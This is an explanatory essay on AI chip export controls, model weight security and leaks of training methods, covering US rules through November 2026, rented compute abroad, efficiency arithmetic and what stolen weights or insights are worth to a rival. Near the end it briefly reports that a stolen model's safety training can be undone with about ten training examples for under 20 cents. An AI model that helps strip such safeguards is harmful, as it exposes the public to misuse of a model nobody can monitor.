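# Model weight security and the weakening of AI chip controls

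## Chips, weights and methods as three things to control

AI chip controls are government restrictions on the sale of the specialised processors that companies use to build and run the most capable AI systems. The United States has restricted such sales to China since October 2022 to slow its rival's technological and especially military progress. Model weight security means protecting the file of learned numbers that the chips produce and that makes up a finished AI model. The two are connected because a country that cannot buy the chips may still get the file, or the know-how that went into it, and the chip restrictions would then achieve less than their designers hoped.

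### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, compute and algorithms as the three technical inputs to such a model. Data is the text, images and other material that the model learns from. Compute is the processing power of AI chips, counted in operations for a single training run and in chips for the total that a company or country owns. Algorithms cover the model's architecture, which is its layout before it has learned anything, and the procedure for training it.

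Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that let a developer build a better model with the same compute. For example, the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind today's language models, let developers get much better results from their data and compute. Its inventors needed about as much of both as researchers already had.

Training turns these inputs into a model. The developer fixes an architecture and assembles a dataset, and the weights start out as more or less arbitrary numbers. The chips then run through the data. For a language model, they predict the next word, compare the prediction with the actual word, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Afterwards the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human graders prefer.

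Training produces the model weights, which RAND (2024), an American research institute, describes as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, but copying them costs almost nothing compared with producing them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and estimates that the computation for GPT-4 would take a single chip thousands of years.

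Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and its costs are very different from those of training. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Someone who has obtained the weights needs only inference chips and the model's architecture to use them, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while a frontier training run takes many thousands.

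The compute needed to run a model grows with the number of users. Inference for a popular service takes more compute in total than training does, and Amazon's cloud business once said inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. A thief with a few dozen chips could query a stolen model freely, but would need a large fleet to offer it to millions of people or run thousands of copies at once.

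The maker of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells access through an interface, so customers can send questions and receive answers without holding the model. A rival can still train its own model on those answers, a practice known as distillation. The maker of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, and RAND points out that securing particular copies then no longer has any value.

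### Why governments chose the chips

A point of control has to matter, and somebody has to be able to control it. There is a strong case that compute matters. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, according to data used by Sastry and colleagues. Chips improved far more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They bought more because it improved their models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's average error falls smoothly, as a power law, as compute, data and model size increase. These laws are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can appear abruptly, and some specialised systems do impressive things with little compute. But a developer of frontier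 general-purpose models is at a serious disadvantage without chips.

Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few suppliers produce it.

Large AI clusters are hard to hide. One that Amazon announced shortly before the paper appeared held 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. The buildings that house such clusters need permits and power connections, and most are easy to find on satellite images, though an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site. An observer who finds the building still does not know whether the machines in it are training a model, serving one or doing something unrelated to AI.

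Excludability means that the holder of a thing can keep others from using it. Whoever has a chip can disconnect everyone else, and computing power that one user is consuming is unavailable to others. A hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access once the operator notices, whereas a hacker who copies a file keeps it. But only the holder of a chip can exclude others, and an exporting government gives up possession at the sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls presuppose the ability to check who uses a chip after the sale, spot diversion through third countries and stop restricted firms from renting equivalent compute in the cloud, but the controls themselves do not provide these abilities.

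Compute is also easy to measure. Officials can count chips, look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, and write a threshold into law. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. No comparable figure exists for the talent of a research team.

The fourth property, concentration of supply, did the most to make export controls possible. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that controlling them controls who gets the product, and AI chips pass through several. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors of this type. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch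 company ASML builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Chipmaking can become less concentrated, and the controls give China a reason to speed that up. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that Beijing was already pursuing a national semiconductor policy in 2014, so the controls did not start the effort. But CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors* concludes that they clearly accelerated it, while making only limited progress towards their own goals. Ansari also thinks that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for hardware controls to work is getting shorter.

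### Weights and insights against the same four properties

Sastry and colleagues also rated the other inputs to AI, and the resulting trained model, on the four properties. The table gives their ratings for chips, trained models (the weights) and algorithms (the nearest match to insights). The ratings are the group's judgements and aren't based on measurements.

| Property | Chips | Weights | Algorithmic insights |
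|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Low | Medium |
| Few suppliers | High | High | Medium |

Weights and methods score low on detection because using a copy takes so little. A few dozen chips running a copied model in an ordinary data centre look like any other few dozen chips, and a training technique leaves no outward trace. The quantity of weights can be measured in bytes, but file size is a poor guide to what a model can do.

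The "medium" rating for excludability averages two very different conditions. A developer can exclude everyone while it holds the only copy of the weights, but hardly anyone after they are published or stolen, because whoever has a copy can make more for free. Patents, contracts and criminal law, the usual remedies for unwanted copying, work badly across borders and restrain law-abiding people more than the people they are meant to stop. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

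Weights get their one high mark in the table because only some tens of organisations develop frontier models. The original weights are therefore kept in a small number of places that a government could identify and a security team could guard. This gives lab security policies a chance to control access to the weights, but only while no other copies exist.

RAND judges a model's weights easier to protect than its architecture. The weights can take up terabytes, which take time to move over a network, and a defender can watch for the transfer. Few of the people who work with a model need to read the whole file, so a developer can place it behind an interface that answers queries and resists copying. An architecture is far smaller and can leave through a network or in an engineer's memory. Many employees also need to know it to do their jobs, including the researchers who look for improvements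 and the engineers who make the model run faster. The same reasoning applies to most algorithmic insights. Developers can at least publish less about their methods, and they do. OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 in 2023 than it had about GPT-2 in 2019.

### Export licences and the American chip controls

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given recipient. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them come under 3A090 and 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use.

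A licence requirement is different from a ban, as the law firm Katten stresses in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials may grant or refuse an application, and much depends on the review policy that a rule prescribes. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 advanced AI chips needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country.

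The current series of controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that cut Chinese organisations off from the chips most relevant to AI and from much of the equipment for making them. In October 2023 the agency extended the rule to chips sold in third countries for companies with headquarters in China or Macau, though the text did not expressly cover renting, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide system of licensing tiers, and it added a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump loosened policy further by saying that Nvidia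 could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China in return for a payment to the US government, a decision that the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091. But it also tightened policy by adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

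Export law covers more than shipments of goods. The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export to include any transmission out of the United States, so sending a controlled file abroad counts. It also includes the release of controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that the law treats the release as an export to the foreign person's own country. An engineer in California who explains a controlled technique to a visiting Chinese colleague may therefore have exported it to China. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a permanent resident or a naturalised citizen, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. Methods spread mainly through the people who know them, and the deemed-export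 rule is the part of export law that comes closest to covering this, but it applies only to technology the government has put on the control list.

### What a "lead" means

Arguments about chip controls are usually about whether the controls preserve a lead. "Lead" can mean the number of months until a follower has a model as capable as the leader's current one, or a ratio of compute, such as four times as many chips or a training run with ten times as many operations.

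A compute advantage can be roughly converted into a lead in time. If the leader's training compute doubles every T months, a follower with R times less compute, growing at the same rate, reaches the leader's present level after about T × log₂(R) months. This assumes that both sides use compute equally well. With the six-month doubling time above, a fourfold advantage in compute is worth about a year and a tenfold advantage about twenty months. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't estimate any country's actual lead.

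The weak assumption is that both sides use compute equally well. Capability depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used with it. If the follower with a quarter of the chips learns methods twice as efficient as the leader's, it has half the leader's effective compute, and its one-year lag shrinks to six months without it gaining any chips. Stolen weights make the two senses of being behind differ even more. A follower that copies the leader's newest model is zero months behind on that model, but still has only a quarter of the chips to run it and train the next one.

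## How efficiency gains and rented chips weaken chip controls

A country under chip controls can still use new methods to train better models on the chips it already has. Its companies may be able to rent chips abroad that they can't buy, and the exporting government may license some sales. Smuggling also adds to the supply. Governments can restrict rentals and refuse licences, but they can't stop methods from improving.

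### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how investment becomes AI performance in two steps. The price performance of hardware determines the compute budget b that an investment i buys, so b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency determines the performance p that a model reaches with that budget, so p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time because chips do more work per dollar and better methods get more out of each operation.

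Efficiency gains lower the investment needed to reach a given performance, so more actors can reach it. This is the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Efficiency gains also increase the performance that a given investment buys. This is the performance effect, and it benefits the richest actor too. Suppose a model gains some ability X once its performance passes a certain level. As efficiency improves, the largest investor reaches that level first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor has models with abilities well beyond X.

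How this affects chip controls depends on their purpose. If a government wants its own developers to stay ahead, the performance effect helps, because the same progress that lets a follower catch up with last year's model also improves this year's. If it wants to keep a rival from ever having a particular ability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, the controls can only delay the rival, because the access effect eventually brings that ability within reach.

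Being ahead also matters less in tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing from further progress and smaller actors catch up. But Pilz and colleagues note that a slight edge can be decisive where rivals compete directly, as in algorithmic trading. Military uses could be of either kind.

The basic model assumes that all actors learn new methods at the same time and that their investment stays constant. In practice, the leading companies keep many discoveries to themselves and have increased their spending much faster than others, both of which widen their lead. A country under chip controls also gets only part of the access effect, because it can use published methods but can't freely buy the newer chips that make computation cheaper. How fast methods improve therefore matters more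 to it than falling hardware prices.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. In an early estimate cited by Pilz and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell by 97.7% in seven years. Such figures depend on the chosen level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that the pace Hernandez and Brown estimated could vary about tenfold between an easy and a difficult threshold. Early models can reach an easy threshold just by using more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little.

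The usual estimate is that the efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives a newer and higher estimate. It uses 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then relates capability C to training compute F with the equation C = k log F + b, where k is the gain in capability from more compute and b reflects the quality of the methods.

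To separate the two, the group estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

That central estimate rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. One family gives fourfold progress, another gives fivefold, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but don't know what causes it. Their full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When they looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

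The equation assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. The group says that savings might be larger at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but it lacked the data to test this. If they are, a developer with few chips saves less compute than average with a new method, and the access effect is weaker for the countries that chip controls target.

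Shared progress in methods also shortens the lead that a given compute advantage provides. If methods improve g-fold a year and a follower's compute grows c-fold a year, a follower with 1/R of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after log R / log(gc) years. The table applies this formula to a tenfold gap, assuming that the follower learns every method as soon as the leader does. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts for any country.

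| Yearly gain from methods | Follower's compute stays fixed | Follower's compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 20 months |
| Threefold | 25 months | 11 months |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 9 months |
| Ninefold | 13 months | 8 months |

With sixfold progress, a tenfold advantage is worth about nine months instead of twenty, even though the ratio of chips hasn't changed. If the follower's compute is growing quickly, raising the rate of progress from threefold to ninefold shortens that lead by only three months. The exact rate matters much more for a follower that can't get any more chips.

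### Renting chips in third countries

The American rule of October 2023 stopped companies based in China from buying the most advanced chips through other countries, but apparently they could still rent time on those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance.

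Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to the National Law Review. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Import figures can't show how much of this capacity Chinese customers used, though, so the scale of this renting is much less certain than the fact that it happens.

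According to BIS (2026), the interim final rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the centre is providing, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

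TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 of them to pass the threshold. Five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, would also pass it. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence.

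A cluster of 758 H100s is small for a frontier developer, but not trivial. A customer running the chips at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could perform 10^25 operations in about six months. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. In 2025 most developers still trained with 16-bit numbers, which would roughly double the time.

The rule makes sellers do most of the checking. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting capacity between sites that work as a single pool, and they need permission themselves to switch chips they already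 have to a restricted use. Computing that serves only commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the exporter reports it.

Other provisions cover goods regardless of who rents them. The rule adds a licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, which doesn't apply if the recipient is an American company or has an American parent. It adds a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. It also makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own advanced chip and have a foreign factory make it.

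The rule still doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Chinese company could also rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for one large training run, whose chips must exchange data constantly, but much less so for inference, where each copy of a model can work alone.

The legal basis for restricting remote access is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it explicit power to do so, which passed the House but hasn't become law. The agency now maintains that its 2023 rule always applied when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Tom's Hardware reports in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that 51% of their business must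 come from non-Chinese companies.

It is too early to see effects. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026).

### Licensed sales of the H200

While Congress was pushing to restrict cloud access to chips, the US government resumed licensing H200 sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that these moves sent mixed signals about what the United States wants to achieve. Buyers also gain more from a sale than from a rental, since the seller can't later cut off access.

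The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that President Trump had refused to release, but it was better than any chip China made. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank analysis that favours tight controls, reports that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at the time. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and it often limits inference. The analysis estimates that Chinese labs could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money.

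Its central estimates compare the computing power that the United States and China would get from chips produced in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much as China if developers calculated with 8-bit numbers, and 49 times as much if American companies made full use of the faster 4-bit mode, which Blackwell chips have but Hopper chips lack. Unrestricted H200 sales to China would reduce the ratio to between 1.3 and 4.0 in the 8-bit case and between 2.1 and 6.7 in the 4-bit case, depending mostly on how much China buys.

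The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the sales themselves because its baseline excludes smuggling, while the scenarios with H200 sales include some smuggled Blackwells. The baseline also covers only one year's production under perfectly effective controls. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the current ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9:1 and 12:1, which is a more realistic starting point.

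A BIS rule of 13 January 2026 limited Chinese customers to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States and required applicants to certify that the exports wouldn't reduce supply to American customers. AI Frontiers estimates that this allows as many as two million chips, while the Institute for Progress estimates up to one million, which would still have about four times the computing power of China's own chip production for the year. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold around two million H200s in the United States, and half of that matches the lower figure.

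Both figures are the maximum the rule allows, and actual deliveries depend partly on the Chinese government. Chinese regulators had already banned imports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls.

American chip sales to China would matter less if each chip replaced a Chinese one, but the Institute for Progress thinks this is unlikely. Chinese factories can't meet domestic demand, so imported chips would add to the total. Beijing can also use procurement rules to reserve customers for Huawei, whatever the United States sells. In November 2026, President Trump defended selling the less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

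### What chips still limit

China's difficulty in making AI chips is the best evidence that the chokepoint still works. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese output would be 1–2% of American output in 2026 if the United States and its allies kept their controls on chipmaking equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion, even though it generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and two million in 2026. Huawei's output would still have only about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

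Both analyses argue for strict controls, so a reader might discount them somewhat. But in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI article not premised on that argument, Blablová and Rahman (2025) also found major bottlenecks, even though Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures of speed and data transfer.

Raw output also overstates how useful Chinese chips are, because Huawei's software is prone to faults that get worse in large clusters. The Institute for Progress says that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, failed to complete a training run after the authorities pushed it to use Huawei's chips, and that Chinese developers train their models overwhelmingly on American chips.

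A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a country's researchers can run, how many companies can train frontier models, how many people can use those models and how long a model can work on each question. More efficient methods ease all of these limits, but they also help the country with more chips.

Measuring how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the frontier in time requires comparing the models themselves. National totals count every chip, but a model's quality depends on how many chips one developer can use together and how good its methods are. An open-weight release also gives a finished model to people who could never have trained it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so a model 0.2 units behind is a little over four months behind. In late 2025 the ten best models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were all within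 about 0.2 units of each other, even though their developers had different amounts of compute.

There is therefore little evidence that the manufacturing chokepoint itself has weakened, and production estimates mostly suggest the opposite. There is much stronger evidence that the chokepoint gives the United States less control than it once seemed to. The Trump administration issued the November rule because companies could use American chips without buying them, and the H200 decision shows that a government can choose to give up part of its advantage. Improving methods also shorten the lead that the remaining advantage provides, though estimates of by how much still vary widely.

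## Why a lead in chips can be lost through leaks

Renting or buying chips gives a country more computing power of its own. A leak gives it the results of someone else's. A hacker might copy the weights of a new model, for example, or an engineer might explain a secret training technique to a friend at another company. The argument that chip controls need secrecy has three premises:

1. Chips buy capability. A developer with more chips can train better models and run them on more tasks.
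2. A leak passes on capability without the purchase. Someone who obtains the weights or the methods avoids some or all of the cost of producing them.
3. The recipient can use what has leaked, either by running the model or by building on the methods.

A government that restricts chips to protect a lead must therefore also keep model weights and algorithmic insights from reaching its rival. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner even claims that an adversary could match trillions of dollars of investment by stealing one file.

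The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the rival couldn't soon get something just as good without the leak. If it could, secrecy would protect very little. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over this assumption.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as its rival. Both start with the same methods, and neither adds any chips. Methods improve threefold a year. The leader has just used all its chips to train a model, M.

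The rival has a tenth of the compute it would need to train M itself. If it learns every new method straight away, then by the previous section's formula it can match M after

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

With sixfold progress it takes about 1.3 years.

Now suppose that the leader makes all of the next year's discoveries and keeps them secret, while the rival makes none. At the end of the year, the rival still has only a tenth of what it needs for M. The leader has ten times the chips and methods three times as good, so it has thirty times the rival's effective compute.

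If all these methods then leak, the rival can do three times as much with each chip. Its shortfall against M drops from tenfold to about 3.3-fold, so it is 1.1 years from matching M instead of 2.1. The leader's overall advantage falls from thirtyfold to tenfold. Leaked methods alone can't reduce it further, because the leader can use the same methods on ten times as many chips.

If the weights of the leader's newest model leak, a rival has that model at once. The rival is still just as short of chips, and it learns only the secret methods it can work out from the weights.

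| What leaks after one year | Rival's shortfall against M | Leader's advantage in training the next model | Leader's advantage in chips for running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10-fold | 30-fold | 10-fold |
| One year of methods | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Weights of the newest model | None | 30-fold | 10-fold |

After a leak of methods, a government that wants its own developers to stay ahead still has a tenfold advantage, but one that wants to keep the rival from gaining M's abilities has a year less before that happens. With sixfold annual progress, the rival would be only 1.7-fold short of M after the leak and could match it in a little over three months.

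The example exaggerates the effect of a leak because it assumes that the rival had found none of the methods. Real rivals read published papers and employ good researchers. If the rival had already made half of the year's progress (a 1.7-fold gain), the leak would give it only another 1.7-fold gain.

Chinese AI models trail American ones by less than the formula in the previous section suggests. For a sixteenfold gap in computing power and a rival whose compute doubles every six months, the formula gives a lag of ten to thirteen months, depending on whether methods improve sixfold or threefold a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly sixteen times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat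 as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may grow to as much as nine months.

That formula already assumes that the rival learns every method immediately, so leaked methods can't explain why the real lag is shorter. Possible explanations include rented and smuggled chips, the large share of American compute that goes to serving customers, and copying from finished models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Comparing national chip totals with benchmark scores is too rough to distinguish between these explanations.

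### What weights and insights are worth to a rival

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts the theft of model weights with the theft of algorithmic insights. Someone with a frontier model's weights can run, adapt and benefit from the model without doing any more research. A stolen insight doesn't provide a model to run, but the thief can apply it to several generations of their own models.

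One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model to give answers people prefer. A rival that had learned the technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained from then on much more useful, even though it wouldn't have gained a finished model.

The advantage from stealing a model or an insight is temporary. A stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft, while newer models surpass it. A thief that was six months behind would have had an equally good model six months later, so it gains only what it does with the stolen one during those six months. A stolen insight improves every later training run, but it stops being an advantage once the thief would have discovered it anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time until then the insight's "shelf life" and think it ranges from weeks to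 years.

The value of an insight also depends on how many chips the recipient has. A technique that triples efficiency is worth as much as 200,000 extra chips to a developer that has 100,000, but only 200 extra chips to a group that has 100. The smaller group still can't train a frontier model, though it could sell the insight to someone who can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make an exception for techniques that developers apply after training, many of which are cheap enough for a small team to use on a model it has downloaded. In general, though, leaked insights help a country like China, which already has many chips, more than a terrorist group or a poor state, whereas model weights are useful to anyone with a few dozen suitable chips.

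In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hasty overview, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would reveal much about a developer's methods beyond the model's architecture. One exception would be a model trained on the developer's internal documents, since the thief could ask it about them.

Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be more valuable to steal. If such a model made its owner's research five times faster, a country that stole it could speed up its own research. The two kinds of leak would then be harder to tell apart, because the stolen weights would produce new insights. The country would still need chips to run many copies of the model and test the ideas they generate, so with a tenth of the leader's chips it would probably get much less than the fivefold speed-up.

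### Whether chips still buy capability

If chips stopped mattering, a lead in chips would give no advantage for a leak to erode. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 led some people to think this was happening. Its V3 and R1 models were competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks, even though the company trained them with roughly a tenth of the compute and budget.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3 covered only the final run, not the earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek's methods reduced the number of chips it needed, but it still needed a great many.

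More recent evidence comes from Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by a former OpenAI researcher, which studied six open-weight models that four Chinese companies released since April 2026. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* explains how the group identified the chips used to train them. The finished weights retain traces of the random numbers that training started from. Those numbers depend partly on the hardware that generated them, so the researchers looked for the chip and settings that would reproduce the traces.

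All six models matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the company isn't allowed to export to China. The researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. They estimate that two of the Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. The traces show what kind of chip a developer used but not where it was, so the companies may have rented some of the chips abroad.

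These companies employ some of the world's best specialists in efficient training. If their methods were a good substitute for advanced chips, the companies would have had little reason to spend this much. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also finds that more compute in the initial training run still improves models. It adds that a growing share of recent progress comes from later stages, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Developers still need chips for these later stages.

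### What a thief without enough chips can do

A thief who saves the cost of training still has to pay for inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a scenario in which this would make weights much less attractive to steal. In it, training compute levels off at about GPT-5's level, and developers get better results by using a hundred times as much compute on each task. Running costs would then far exceed the training costs that a thief avoids. A given number of chips could run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number of copies a hundred times more slowly.

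Even without such a shift, a rival short of chips can't use a stolen model on the leader's scale. Banerjee thinks a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because OpenAI's larger supply of chips would let it charge less.

As this objection shows, stolen weights wouldn't put the rival level with the leader, but they could still do harm because some uses need very little computing. Ord gives the example of someone who wants excellent performance on a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain a biological weapon. Heavy use of inference could even make this easier, since a weaker model might reach the necessary level if it computes for long enough. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version of the paper, Ord (2025) expected inference scaling to make securing weights less important. In the later version, Ord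 expects it to do so only "somewhat".

The thief could also remove the model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training, at a cost of less than 20 cents. A developer that sells access to its model can watch for such attempts and close the customer's account, but it has no such control over a stolen copy.

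Running costs also fall over time. Gomes reports that the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year, so most of the saving must have come from better software and from smaller models that reached the same level. A thief would get only part of this saving, because newer, smaller models don't make the stolen one cheaper to run. Even so, a stolen model that is expensive to run at first will probably be much cheaper to run two years later, and its abilities may still be dangerous then.

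Stolen weights don't give the thief the capacity to build the next model. Gomes argues similarly that countries that depend on models developed elsewhere don't gain the ability to train one just because they can run one cheaply. Stolen methods do help with training, but the recipient needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use them. China has plenty of engineers and a substantial number of chips, so it can build on leaked methods, but few other rivals of the United States could.

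### Open-weight models close behind the frontier

Keeping a model secret protects only its lead over the best model a rival could otherwise get. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and found that the gap had shortened. If the best open model is five months behind, a thief who steals a released closed model gains at most five months. For this reason, Banerjee doubts that other states would pay much for stolen weights.

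*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stealing weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That claim is hard to reconcile with such a short gap, at least for a general-purpose model already on sale. It is more plausible for methods that competitors wouldn't have found for a long time.

Open models also weaken the case for secrecy as a way to prevent misuse. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that extra inference shrinks the gap between closed and open models, so malicious users may choose an open model instead of trying to get round a closed one's safeguards. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had already used DeepSeek's open model to attack organisations in 14 countries.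 Better protection of American weights wouldn't have stopped them from using that model.

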